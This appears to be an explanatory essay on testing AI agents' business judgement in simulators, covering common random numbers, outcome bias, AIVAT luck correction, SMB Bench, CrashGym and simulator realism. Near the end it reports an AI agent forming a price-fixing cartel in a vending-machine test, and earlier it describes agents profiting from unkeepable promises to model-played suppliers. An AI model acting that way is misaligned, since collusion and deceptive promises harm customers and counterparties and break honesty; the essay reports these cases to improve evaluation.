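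The usual remedy is to keep several lists of random numbers. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) describes a simulator with a separate list for each type of decision, such as whether someone catches a disease or how long the incubation lasts. CEO-Bench has separate random number generators for its components. An agent that pays for market research therefore discovers new customer groups in the same order, whatever prices it has set.

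Separate lists solve only part of the problem, because order still matters within each list. If a price cut brings in one extra customer, the draws for all later customers may shift. A shift like this may have contributed to the differences between GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs, so those differences don't perfectly isolate the agent's own randomness.

Buffalo and colleagues propose to abandon the lists and calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event:

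*U*_e = *g*(*s*, *e*)

Here *s* is the seed, *e* is a label such as "supplier 7, fire, week 10", and *g* is a fixed function that scrambles them into a number between 0 and 1. The fire then depends on the same number in both runs, however many quotes either agent has requested. A tester can check an existing simulator by running a fixed rule twice, the second time with an extra action that should have no effect. If the results differ, the draws aren't aligned. Identical results are a good sign but don't prove that every event is aligned.

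### When the same luck has different effects

Even when two runs have the same events at the same times, those events affect the agents differently once their histories have diverged. A fire at supplier 7 ruins an agent that buys everything there and hardly affects one that stopped buying there in week three. Sakib gives examples from simulated office software, where the same fault can have different consequences depending on what each agent has already changed. If two runs by the same agent share their chance events, the variance of the difference between them falls from 2(σ²_world + σ²_agent) to 2σ²_agent. The agent's own randomness and its interaction with events remain.

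This remainder can be large. *CEO Arena* pairs its comparisons by seed and company, and its researchers repeated all the runs on one seed twice. Across the three sets of runs, Qwen 3.8 Max averaged −$20,000, $26,000 and −$52,000, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $87,000, $17,000 and $67,000. GPT-6 Astra came first all three times, so large differences between agents can persist despite the noise.

One agent's effect on another's earnings was much less stable. The researchers compared five estimates of the effect for each of 56 pairs, and the average was larger than the standard deviation in only four pairs. Calculated from the published figures, the variance among the three repeats on one seed was roughly three-quarters of the variance among three different seeds, so changing the seed added fairly little to the variation that the agents produced by themselves. This calculation is rough because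 the pairs share many of the same runs. The rival agents in that market also add randomness, so a simulation with one agent may be less noisy.

A tester with a limited budget has to choose between more seeds and more runs on each. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, study the same choice for test questions. In terms of seeds, the variance of an agent's average result is

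σ²_world/*n* + σ²_agent/(*nT*)

for *n* seeds with *T* runs on each. Extra runs on the same seeds reduce only the second term, while extra seeds reduce both. Suppose the hospital can afford 24 runs of the purchasing agent, whose luck share was 80 per cent. Three seeds with eight runs on each would leave a standard error of about $59,000 on its average savings, compared with about $23,000 for 24 seeds with one run on each. Running any rival agent on those 24 seeds as well would keep the advantage of pairing.

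With one run per seed, however, the hospital couldn't tell how much the agent's results vary when the seed stays the same. Running each of twelve seeds twice raises the standard error to about $31,000, but it shows whether the agent that saved money in one run would have signed a reckless contract in the next. The hospital will have to live with the result of a single run, so this information is probably worth the lost precision.

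## How can a decision be scored apart from how it turned out?

Running an agent on many seeds shows how well it does on average, but someone reviewing a single glove contract wants to know whether signing it was sensible. The contract's outcome is the easiest evidence to find, and people give it too much weight.

### Outcome bias

People tend to rate a decision more highly when it turns out well, which psychologists call outcome bias. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated this in five studies. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. On a scale from −3 to 3, students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. The students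 had all the information the physician had, so the outcome gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision.

| Study | Participants | What they judged | Effect of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions | +0.70 on a scale from −3 to 3 |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions | +3.5 to +5.0 on a scale from −30 to 30 |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money | +9.9 on the same scale |
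| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions and the physician's future competence | +2.9 for the decision (same scale), +3.4 for competence (0 to 100) |
| 5 | 111 | Another student's choice between two decks of cards | After wins, 18 of 56 trusted the other student more and 1 trusted them less; after losses, 5 of 55 trusted them more and 20 less |

The fourth study matters most for deciding whether to trust an agent, because the bias affected predictions. Students expected physicians whose patients did well to be more competent, although they knew other staff carried out the operations.

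In the card study, a red card won $20 for both students. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. Some participants read that the other student had drawn from the unknown deck and then switched to the evenly split one. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones. The students who lost had made the better decision, but 12 of 29 participants became less willing to let such a student choose for them. Only one of 29 became less willing after the student had won.

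Most of the participants Baron and Hershey asked agreed that outcomes shouldn't count. Four people in the first study said they had ignored outcomes, but all four had rated decisions that turned out well higher. Simply telling a grader to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to work.

The effect has held up since the original studies, which had small samples. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first study with 692 people, following a plan registered in advance. Good outcomes raised the ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and by 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count. The original effects were smaller (0.21 to 0.53), probably in part because the original participants rated the same decision with both outcomes, and many remembered and repeated their first answer. Lewis and Simmons (2019) list further demonstrations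 in business, finance, sport, public safety and the military.

Outcomes are reasonable evidence of how good a decision was when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. If a hospital can't see how its agent chose a supplier, the supplier's failure is some reason to suspect a careless choice. In a simulation, the tester can look up everything the agent could have seen, and so has much less need to guess from the result.

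### What the order was worth at the time

Decision analysts treat a choice as a bet and judge it by its expected value. They multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, given what was known at the time, and add up the products.

Suppose a risky supplier has a 0.9 probability of delivering. The hospital gains $1,000 if it delivers and loses $3,000 if it doesn't, so the order's expected value is 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $3,000, or $600. If a safe supplier would gain the hospital $400 for certain, choosing the risky one is the better decision by $200. The difference between the actual result and the expected $600 is luck, which is +$400 if the risky supplier delivers and −$3,600 if it doesn't. Luck averages 0.9 × $400 − 0.1 × $3,600, or zero.

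A tester who looked only at results would need about 280 independent orders to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the $200 advantage, because the results have a standard deviation of $1,200. A tester who knows the probabilities can score the decision from a single order, even before the supplier delivers.

The simulator's code contains the true probability of 0.9, but the agent may not be able to see it. Suppose the records show only that the supplier delivered eight of its last ten orders. A buyer who relied on that rate alone would put the probability at 0.8 and the order's worth at $200, and would sensibly choose the safe supplier. Scoring that choice with the hidden 0.9 would penalise the agent for information it didn't have. It is fairer to average the delivery probability over all the simulated suppliers that could have produced the same records. The risky order is better only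 if that average is above 0.85. If the agent could easily have asked for references, the tester can score its failure to ask as a separate decision.

The calculation changes if a $3,000 loss would end the business. Let *V* be the amount the business can expect to earn in the weeks after this one. The risky order is then worth

0.9(1,000 + *V*) + 0.1(−3,000) = 600 + 0.9*V*

and the safe one is worth 400 + *V*. The risky order is better only if *V* is below $2,000.

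If the agent faces the same choice every week, the tester can find *V* by working backwards from the last week. Nothing follows that week, so the risky order is better and the business is worth $600. With two weeks left, the business is worth 600 + 0.9 × 600, or $1,140. It is worth $1,626 with three weeks left and $2,063 with four. When five weeks remain, *V* is therefore above $2,000, so the safe supplier is the better choice then and in every earlier week. An agent with perfect judgement would buy safely for most of the year and choose the risky order in the last four weeks.

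Gambling at the end of the simulation is right only because the simulation stops. It would be wrong for a hospital that is meant to stay open, so the tester should give the agent credit for the condition it leaves the business in. More generally, a decision's score has to include the value of the position it creates as well as its immediate result.

### Subtracting luck from a result

The same reasoning can remove luck from the result of a whole run. Let *v* be an estimate of how much a position is worth. After each chance event, such as a delivery or a fire, the tester compares the value of the new position with the average value of all the positions that could have followed. The difference is the luck in that event, and the tester subtracts it from the final result, *R*:

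*R*_corrected = *R* − Σ[*v*(after the event) − expected *v*(after the event)]

The expected *v* before an event is, by definition, the average of *v* after it across the possible outcomes. Each bracket therefore averages zero, whatever numbers *v* contains, so subtracting the brackets doesn't change the average result and the correction is unbiased.

The risky order shows what happens when the tester gets something wrong.

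| Tester's assumptions | Score if the supplier delivers | Score if it fails | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | $1,000 | −$3,000 | $600 | $1,200 |
| Everything right | $600 | $600 | $600 | $0 |
| Wrong value: a failure costs only $1,000 | $800 | −$1,200 | $600 | $600 |
| Wrong probability: 0.95 instead of 0.9 | $800 | $800 | $800 | $0 |

An error in the value leaves some luck in the score without changing its average, but an error in the probability changes the average. You can't detect the probability error from the results, because the score is $800 every time.

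Researchers developed this method mainly for poker, where luck can hide even large differences in skill. The program Claudico lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands by a margin that players consider huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) extended luck correction to cover more of the randomness in the game.

AIVAT first corrects for luck in the cards, whose probabilities everyone knows, and then for luck in the program's own random choices. Good players bluff unpredictably, so a program may bluff 30 per cent of the time in some situation, and a bluff that comes at the right moment is partly luck. Finally, AIVAT averages over the other private cards the program could have held. The opponent couldn't see the program's cards and would have acted the same way whichever it held, so one observed hand provides information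 about many possible ones.

In a million simulated hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of the score from 26.0 chips per hand to 8.1, so a tester needs only about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. Because the method is unbiased, a player can't raise its expected score by adapting its play to the correction.

AIVAT requires the probability of every chance event and the complete strategy of at least one player, including how likely that player was to take each action it didn't take. A simulator can supply the probabilities of its chance events, but a language model that writes e-mails to suppliers has no list of possible actions with a probability for each. Testers of such agents will often be able to correct only for chance events. In the same poker experiment, that reduced the standard deviation by only 18 per cent, enough to cut the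 data needed by about a third.

Correcting for luck can turn a loss into evidence of skill. A program called Pluribus lost on average over 10,000 hands against professionals, but AIVAT estimated that its play would be profitable on average. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, accept that conclusion but use the same hands to show how a tester could abuse the method. They chose the value function *v* after seeing the results, and adjusted it to make the corrected results vary as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win by enormous margins, although in poker one player's gain is another's loss. With other value functions, they made every player appear to have won, and then every player appear to have lost, with overwhelming statistical significance each time.

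This doesn't contradict the proof that AIVAT is unbiased, which applies to a value function that the tester fixes in advance. A company that tested its own purchasing agent and picked the value function afterwards could present almost any result it liked. Kim and Sandholm therefore want testers to fix the value function before they see the evaluation data. A poor value function chosen honestly can also make the estimate less precise. One that they trained on a small sample raised the standard error from 88 to 99 thousandths of a big blind (a standard bet) per hand. Giving less weight to hands where its predictions were uncertain lowered the standard error to 75, but that kind of weighting can introduce bias.

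### Replaying a decision

A luck-corrected total still doesn't show which decisions helped. For that, the tester can compare each decision with the one a reference policy would have made in the same position. Let *V*₀ be the result that the reference policy would get on average from the start, and *L*_t the luck at step *t*. Let *D*_t be the value that the agent's decision adds or loses compared with the reference policy's decision, if the reference policy makes all the later ones. Then

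*R* = *V*₀ + Σ*D*_t + Σ*L*_t

If the reference policy always buys from the safe supplier, *V*₀ is $400 and the risky order has a *D* of $200, for a total of $600. Luck is $400 if the supplier delivers, which brings the total to the hospital's $1,000 gain, and −$3,600 if it doesn't, which brings the total to the $3,000 loss.

Counterfactual replay from the morning of the decision can estimate *D*, but what it measures depends on the random events in the replay. If the supplier failed in the original run and the tester keeps the same events, the safe supplier will come out $3,400 better. That is correct in hindsight, but it is the opposite of the answer to the tester's question, which is whether the order was a good bet. To answer that, the tester has to replay both choices many times with new random events after that morning.

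The tester also has to decide how to make the later decisions. Repeating the agent's original actions may make no sense, for example if the agent would keep buying emergency gloves for a shortage that no longer exists. Letting the agent continue is more realistic, but it adds the agent's own randomness and can take a lot of compute. A scripted reference policy takes little compute, but it may fail to use an opportunity that the decision created. If an agent rents a larger warehouse and the script never fills it, the rental will score poorly. The agent will get the credit only later, when its own large orders do better than the script's small ones.

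### Ninety days at a produce wholesaler

SMB Bench combines replay with several other ways of studying decisions. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built it to test whether agents notice and respond to the delayed effects of their own choices. The agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over a simulated 90-day quarter. The business sells to walk-in shoppers and to six regular restaurant and catering accounts. Each morning the agent begins a new conversation, reads its notebook, looks up records and supplier offers, and places orders.

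Some effects of poor buying are hard to see. If the broccoli runs out, the sales records show low sales instead of unmet demand. If the agent delivers too little to a restaurant, it may order less in the following weeks. After three weeks of deliveries 10 per cent short, the restaurant has cut its orders by two-thirds. The agent can prevent this by switching on "cover" for an account. The simulator then buys any missing goods locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price, which uses up cash.

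Each of the six businesses exists in three versions. In the normal version, accounts don't react to short deliveries. In the customer-loss version they do, and in the supplier-shock version the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. The agent sees the same information on day 0 in all three, so it can find out which version it is in only by watching what happens. The final score includes the value of the stock and deducts money for accounts whose orders have shrunk, which discourages the agent from neglecting accounts in the last weeks.

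Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models three times in each of the 18 worlds and obtained 859 valid runs. They compared the models with three reference policies.

| Buyer | How it decides | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect-foresight solver | Plans each day with knowledge of the future | $16,923 |
| Scripted expert | Applies wholesalers' practices to records the agent can also see | $10,795 |
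| GPT-6 Astra, the best model | | $7,749 |
| Fixed buying rule | Orders from recent sales plus a 1.5-day buffer and never adapts | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the worst model | | −$8,667 |

The solver shows how much money a buyer could make, but it is an unfair standard for judgement because no agent can know which lorry will be late. The scripted expert is a better standard, and all 16 models fell at least $3,000 short of it. Only three models beat the fixed rule, which keeps no notes and never changes its method. The third, Claude Fable 5.2, had no statistically clear lead over the rule in the worlds with delayed effects.

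### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Bansal and colleagues studied nine of the models more closely. Accounts reacted to short deliveries in 323 quarters. In 69 of these (21.4 per cent), the agent wrote a note connecting falling orders with its own shortfalls. In just 12 (3.7 per cent), it also protected all six accounts within three mornings of writing the note. Grok 4.7 recorded the connection in 26 quarters but never acted on it that quickly. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed falling orders to outside demand on day 33 and didn't switch on cover until day 71.

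The 3.7 per cent figure makes the models look somewhat worse than they were. Gemini 4 Argon had protected every account by day 14 in all its customer-loss quarters, and an agent that does this early has little chance to notice falling orders and nothing left to fix. Of the 69 agents that wrote down the problem, 12 acted promptly, or about 17 per cent, which is a fairer measure but still a poor record.

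The paired worlds guard against the opposite mistake, which is to credit an agent with learning when it would have changed anyway. Claude Fable 5.1 extended its cover by 13 percentage points between day 14 and day 88 of the customer-loss quarters, but it extended cover by 26 points in the normal quarters, where no customers reacted. The 13-point increase therefore isn't good evidence that it was responding to lost customers. None of the nine models increased its cover by clearly more in the customer-loss quarters than in the normal ones. In both versions of one business, Grok 4.7 wrote that it had no evidence of shortfalls reducing orders. This belief was harmless in the normal version, but in the customer-loss version the unprotected accounts fell to between 11 and 20 per cent of their usual volume.

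In one Gemini 4 Argon run, the agent showed good judgement. It covered two accounts on day 2. On day 10 it compared them with the four unprotected accounts, saw that those four accounts' orders had halved, and covered them the same morning.

Agents also ignored their own forecasts. In 136 cases where a model wrote down how much of a product it expected to sell, it stocked less than 60 per cent of that amount 107 times. To test whether this caution was sensible, Bansal and colleagues took 50 cases in which a product had been out of stock for at least a quarter of the week's opening hours and the agent had written that it should order more. GPT-6 Astra had raised its orders in three of 26 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in five of 24. When Bansal and colleagues replayed these episodes with the orders from the agents' notes, the business's value at the end of the quarter rose by 1.3 to 2.7 per cent of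 sales, so in this simulator the agents should have followed their notes. The replays covered only products that had recently run short, though, and don't show that following every note would raise the business's value.

A score for single decisions can also mislead if it ignores what comes later. When Bansal and colleagues trained a model to reorder onions well on individual mornings, its scores for those mornings rose, but the business's profit over 90 days fell. Onions share lorries, storage and cash with everything else, so a good onion order can be bad for the business. They later trained another model, Qwen3.8-27B, by restarting it from mornings in recorded runs and rewarding it when it finished the quarter with more profit than the original agent. In a business it had never seen, the trained model was more consistent, switching cover off 1.0 times per quarter instead of 5.8. Its average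 loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495, but the difference was only 1.3 standard errors, so it remains uncertain whether the model had also become more profitable.

### Trying every option

SMB Bench can't replay every possible order, because there are thousands each morning. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the agent only two options. It simulates a financial market just before a crash, where the agent can either make a heavily indebted trader sell half its holdings or place standing bids to support the price. Before choosing, the agent may try both in a laboratory copy of the market, which has different random events from the one that counts.

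The simulator then runs each option eight times in the target market, using the same random inputs for both. The agent's regret is the average result of the better option minus the average result of the one it chose. Regret is zero if the agent picks the better option and otherwise grows with the size of the mistake. The figure is exact for those eight repeats, though different random inputs would give a slightly different one.

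GPT-5.6 Luna's average regret fell from 8.9 to 3.8 when it could use the laboratory, and it chose the better option in 37 of 48 cases instead of 30. Its regret was 6.5 when Lu and colleagues gave it a fake laboratory that always returned the same results from an unrelated market. The difference between the real and fake laboratories could be due to chance, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from Luna's experiments and how much from seeing what a crash generally looks like. With only 24 markets, even the overall improvement is borderline significant in the stricter of two statistical tests. Two other models produced too few usable decisions for a comparison.

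A purchasing simulator could use the same design for a few important decisions. If the hospital must choose between renewing a contract and splitting it between two suppliers, the tester can run both options and check whether the agent gathered useful evidence before choosing.

### Grading the reasons instead

Another approach is to ignore the results and grade the reasons the agent gave. This is attractive when nobody can calculate a decision's expected value, and it fits the advice from research on wisdom to examine how people reach their answers. The main danger, as SMB Bench shows, is that an agent can explain a problem without acting on it. Someone who graded only the notebooks would have praised Grok 4.7 for explaining why its customers were leaving, in quarters when it did not act promptly to keep them. The notes would also have revealed little about how training affected Qwen3.8-27B,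 which recognised the effects of empty shelves in its reasoning about 85 per cent of the time both before and after training, although its conduct changed considerably.

The reasoning a tester can read may also omit the actual reason for a decision. Most companies that sell access to their models provide a summary of the model's reasoning, not the full text. Bansal and colleagues examined 91 decisions for which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had recorded in their notebooks why they were holding back an order. The companies' summaries did not include the reason for any of the 91. DeepSeek's unsummarised reasoning included it for 43 of 45 such decisions. A grader should therefore compare the stated reasons with the evidence the agent looked up and the orders it placed, and give little credit for a convincing account written afterwards.

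Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once people know that it happened, so a grader who knows that the supplier failed may think the warning signs were obvious. Hindsight bias and outcome bias can both distort an evaluation, but Baron and Hershey separated them by stating the probabilities in each case. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch's study of opinions about the 2012 London Olympics suggests that the two biases act independently. If so, giving graders the correct probabilities would address hindsight bias but leave outcome bias in place.

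A better remedy is to end the file at the moment of the decision, before the outcome appears. The tester should also choose the decisions at random, because if all the contracts went wrong, the graders could infer how each one ended. Baron and Hershey studied only human participants, and AI graders may be more or less biased than people. To measure an AI grader's bias, the tester can give it the same hundred files twice, in separate conversations, once with good endings and once with bad ones. Any systematic difference between the scores is outcome bias.

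*Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) warns that labels from AI judges can be seriously biased even when most of them are correct. It proposes a method for decisions whose effects a tester can measure only imprecisely. After each change an agent makes, the tester collects data on how things go with and without the change, and uses the data to calculate numbers called e-values. An e-value for the claim "this change helped" averages at most 1 if the claim is true, so a value of 20 or more is strong evidence against it. Another e-value tests the opposite claim. Combining the e-values gives upper and lower bounds on how many of the agent's decisions were correct, even if the decisions affect each other or the tester stops early. A hospital could use this method for reorder quantities, which it can change every week, but could hardly use it for a five-year contract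 it signs once.

Measurements and expected values cannot determine what the hospital ought to care about. Suppose that when the risky supplier fails, a ward goes without gloves for ten days. Ordering from that supplier then gains $200 on average over the safe order, but leaves the ward without gloves for an average of one day. If the tester leaves that day out of the score, the score will favour the risky supplier no matter how precisely it removes luck. The tester would do better to report the money and the days separately, and let people at the hospital say whether they would accept the exchange. Their answers may differ, and an agent that recognised the conflict and asked them would have shown good judgement that isn't reflected in either number.

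### Corrections inside an inaccurate simulator

All of these corrections inherit the simulator's errors. If real suppliers like the risky one deliver only 80 per cent of the time, the order is really worth $200, and the safe supplier is better. Luck correction using the simulator's figure of 90 per cent will still score the order at $600, and the results will have no spread from which the tester could notice the error. Replays and regret have the same weakness because the simulator also calculates what would have followed from the option the agent rejected.

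The finding that agents in SMB Bench were slow to protect their customers depends on the assumption that restaurants cut their orders after short deliveries. Bansal and colleagues wrote that rule themselves, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested it in live businesses. If real restaurants were more forgiving, an agent that went without cover and saved its cash might be making the better decision.

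## Are the simulated consequences realistic enough?

Every simulator, including SMB Bench, depends on its designers' assumptions about an action's consequences. If those assumptions are wrong, the tester may reward choices that would do harm in a real hospital.

### Looking real and responding correctly

Testing judgement in a simulator means comparing choices, so the results have to change in the right way when the agent acts differently. A purchasing simulator that fails to do this is useless for the test, even if it has convincing invoices, grumpy emails and real product names.

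Even a perfect match with the hospital's records doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that, regardless of order size, 5 per cent of glove orders arrive late in ordinary months and 40 per cent in shortages. Suppose also that worried staff place 80 per cent of their large orders during shortages, but only 10 per cent of their small ones. In the records, 33 per cent of large orders would then arrive late, compared with 8.5 per cent of small ones.

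A simulator that draws delays from these records according to order size will reproduce the hospital's history accurately. But when an agent places a large order in an ordinary month, the order will be late 33 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. An agent that sensibly stocks up before a shortage will score badly for it. The designers could fix this by making delays depend on shortages rather than order size, but they would first have to suspect that shortages were the cause.

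### Written rules and improvised consequences

CEO-Bench uses written rules even for negotiations with large customers. The agent sends a customer a few combinations of plan and price, and if none is acceptable the customer replies with a counter-offer:

C_r = C_max − γ^r (C_max − *f* C_max)

Here C_max is the most the customer would pay for the quality on offer, *f* is the fraction of C_max that the customer offers first, *r* counts the rounds after the first offer, and γ sets how slowly the offers rise. If C_max is $100, *f* is 0.7 and γ is 0.5 (illustrative values), the customer offers $70, then $85, then $92.50. After a set number of rounds, the customer stops replying.

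The formula is consistent, so a tester can work out what a good negotiator would have earned. But an agent can't get a better price by explaining how the product would save the customer money, or lose the deal by being rude, because the formula includes neither factor.

A language model that improvises the consequences can respond to actions the designers never thought of. If the hospital's agent proposes sharing a warehouse with the hospital next door, a model playing the neighbour can discuss it. But nobody can inspect the rule behind the model's answer. It may answer differently next time, or agree to something no real business would accept.

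Chen and colleagues say that in Vending-Bench, a supplier played by a language model can reward an agent's unrealistic promises. Suppose the hospital's agent writes that it will triple its orders next year if the supplier halves its price today. A real supplier would probably ask for a signed commitment, but one played by a model might simply agree. If nothing in the simulation enforces the promise, the agent makes money without having to keep it, and may write in its notes that such promises work.

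Andon Labs had already made the simulation harder in Vending-Bench 2 before this criticism appeared, by adding suppliers that try to cheat and deliveries that come late or not at all. Chen and colleagues criticize both versions but don't describe a particular case, and Andon Labs doesn't seem to have replied publicly. The changes may not have solved the problem, because a supplier that cheats an agent can still accept everything the agent says as true.

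Designers can also let a model write the dialogue while fixed rules limit the terms it can agree to. A supplier played by a model could bargain freely but never sell below cost, and the simulator could record any discount on future orders in a contract and enforce it. CEO-Bench does something similar with the agent's social media posts. A judge, presumably a language model, scores each customer group's reaction from −1 to 1, and a formula turns the score into a limited rise or fall in new prospects, so one bad judgement about a post can't greatly inflate the company's results.

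Testers can look for flaws in a simulation by running scripts that misbehave on purpose. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) did this in a simulated marketplace where an agent runs an international wholesale shop for 30 simulated days, starting with $80,000. A script that covered its full costs while staying competitive finished with $144,069 on average. A script with an extreme markup finished with $93,806, and one that sold goods close to their purchase cost finished with $35,697 despite taking 573 orders. A tester could also write a script that makes empty promises to every supplier and see whether it earns more than an honest one. Such tests show whether the rules work as the designers intended, but not whether real markets work that way, since Pan and colleagues also decided what counted as competent pricing.

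### How small errors grow

Even careful rules contain small errors, which can build up over a long run. Let *e* be the largest possible difference between the simulator's probability and the real probability of any event at the next step, known as the total variation distance. If a supplier really fails in 1.1 per cent of weeks and the simulator uses 1.0 per cent, *e* is 0.001.

Suppose the agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each of *H* steps. Imagine the real and simulated worlds running side by side, with the same agent in both. It is possible to pair up their chance events so that the two worlds part ways with a probability of at most *e* at each step. By step *t* they have had *t* − 1 opportunities to do so, so the probability that they have parted is at most (*t* − 1)*e*. In the worst case, parting costs the agent the whole reward at every later step. The expected reward at step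 *t* is then wrong by at most (*t* − 1)*e*, and the total over the run is wrong by at most

Σ(*t* − 1)*e* = *eH*(*H* − 1)/2

The agent can score at most *H*, so the error is at most *e*(*H* − 1)/2 of that maximum. If *e* is 0.001, that is 2.5 per cent over 50 steps and 25 per cent over 500. The gap between two agents' scores could be wrong by twice as much. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn from rewards, call results of this kind the simulation lemma. It goes back to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002).

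The actual error is usually smaller, because the bound assumes that one mistake by the simulator ruins everything after it. A simulated bankruptcy that wouldn't have happened in reality comes close to doing that, but the effects of many mistakes fade. If the hospital always restocks within ten weeks, a delay that the simulator wrongly produced in March makes no difference in July. When a mistake affects only the next *k* rewards, the error is at most *ke* of the maximum, however long the run. If *k* is 10 and *e* is 0.001, the error is at most 1 per cent.

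Random errors also partly cancel. If simulated costs are wrong by about $100 a week, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the total after 50 weeks will typically be wrong by about $700 (100 × √50), compared with $5,000 if they are always $100 too low. An error that adds the same amount to every agent's score, such as a rent that is too low, disappears when the tester compares agents.

Testers can rarely calculate the bound for a real business, because measuring *e* takes a lot of data. The hospital would need about 78,000 weekly records, or a year of records from 1,500 suppliers, to tell a weekly failure rate of 1.1 per cent from one of 1.0 per cent with the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power.

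### Do the conclusions survive a change of assumptions?

When testers can't measure an error, they can change the assumption behind it and see whether their conclusion still holds. Chen and colleagues did this with the competitor in CEO-Bench. Normally, as the agent's company improves its quality, the competitor raises customers' expectations by 20 to 50 per cent of the accumulated improvement. Weakening the competitor generally helped Claude Sonnet 4.6, and removing it helped a great deal. The scores therefore depend on how strong the competitor is, but it is unclear whether the ranking of the models does, because only one model was tested this way.

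Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days, and no model finished with more money than it started with. They conclude that most models are weak even at short-term goals. However, they don't report how their fixed rule did over 50 days, so the models may have failed because it was hard to make a profit in that time.

The harness made a large difference too. Claude Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code than in Chen and colleagues' own simple harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex. Claude Code and Codex are built for programming, and the agents took fewer actions per simulated day in them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites similar results from software tests. Six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other in one harness, while changing the harness moved Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points.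 The hospital should test an agent in the harness it plans to use, even though the harness isn't part of the simulated world.

A trading experiment provides better evidence on whether assumptions change rankings. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, had 12 policies trade on the same computer-generated prices. Five took their signals from language models and seven followed simple rules, such as buying recent winners. Between settings, only the way the simulator carried out orders changed. In the near-ideal setting, orders went through immediately at the closing price, with small fixed charges. The default setting added a delay, a limit on order size and a higher price for larger orders. Four harsher settings had longer delays, tighter limits, a gap between buying and selling prices, or all of these.

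In volatile markets with two assets, switching from the near-ideal to the default setting reversed the order of 26 of the 66 pairs of policies. Simple rules took the top five places in the near-ideal setting, but language models took four of those places in the default setting. In calm markets, the switch reversed only six pairs.

These results are less dramatic than they look because many of the policies were nearly tied. Xue ranked them by Sharpe ratio, which is very noisy over 12 decisions. The rank correlation between the two settings was 0.21 in the volatile market and 0.82 in the calm one, but the confidence intervals (0.00 to 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.94) overlap. When Xue ranked the policies by total return instead, the correlation in the volatile market rose to 0.70.

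Still, the experiment shows how an assumption can favour one kind of decision. Trading costs mattered most for policies that traded often, so ignoring them helped those policies. A simulator that fills every glove order immediately at the list price would similarly favour an agent that places small, frequent orders over one that keeps a reserve.

It also shows how a sensitivity test can mislead. One of the harsher settings cut the maximum order from 5 per cent of the shares traded in a period to 1 per cent. This made almost no difference, because the accounts held only $100,000 and none of the rule-based policies' orders came near either limit. Testers should therefore check that an assumption affected something during the run before concluding that it doesn't matter.

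### Fitting a simulator to real data

Designers can also base their assumptions on data. Business Arena takes prices, minimum orders and delivery times from 965 offers by 831 suppliers on Alibaba.com, a wholesale trading site. Its tariffs come from World Bank data, its seasonal demand from official retail statistics, and its sudden tariff changes from the trade dispute between the United States and China.

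Rules that Pan and colleagues wrote still determine much of what follows from the agent's actions. The agent competes with 60 scripted sellers. One type aims for 95 per cent of its competitors' median price, or 92 per cent during major festivals. The supplier data make the starting costs realistic, but they can't show how a real rival would react if the agent undercut it.

Parts that are realistic on their own can also be unrealistic in combination. Business Arena fits a year's festivals into 30 simulated days, so they arrive about 12 times faster than in reality. If the delivery times are still those on Alibaba.com, a 15-day delivery takes half a year on the festival calendar, and the agent has to order its Christmas stock in late June.

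Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 15 models, with an average of $188,488 over ten runs on one seed. Pan and colleagues don't compare any of the results with real sellers' earnings, so it is unclear whether Gemini 3.1 Pro would also do best with a real shop.

As with replays of past events, the data are little help in simulating actions that nobody took. The designers could extend a trend, but a supplier that tolerates payment 60 days late may stop delivering when payment is 90 days late. An agent may well try things that no human buyer has tried, so the simulator is least reliable where the agent's judgement differs most from the judgement of the people in the records. Testers can at least count how many of an agent's decisions fall outside the range of the data and check whether its score depends on them.

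### Consequences that are usually missing

To keep runs affordable, Chen and colleagues left compliance, security and fundraising out of CEO-Bench, so an agent faces no penalty for failing to protect its customers' data. They also reduced the product to a single measure of quality, because they found no reliable way to evaluate a model's ideas for changing it.

A simulation without legal consequences can reward misconduct as good management. In one of Andon Labs' tests, several agents ran vending machines at the same location. Futurism reports that Claude formed a cartel to fix prices, and that the price of bottled water rose to $3. A real company that did this would risk prosecution, but in a test scored only on money, the higher price counts as a success.

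Business Arena does include some law. The fine for the *k*th sale without a required permit is

F_k = max($500, 15% of the order's value) × min(*k*, 5)

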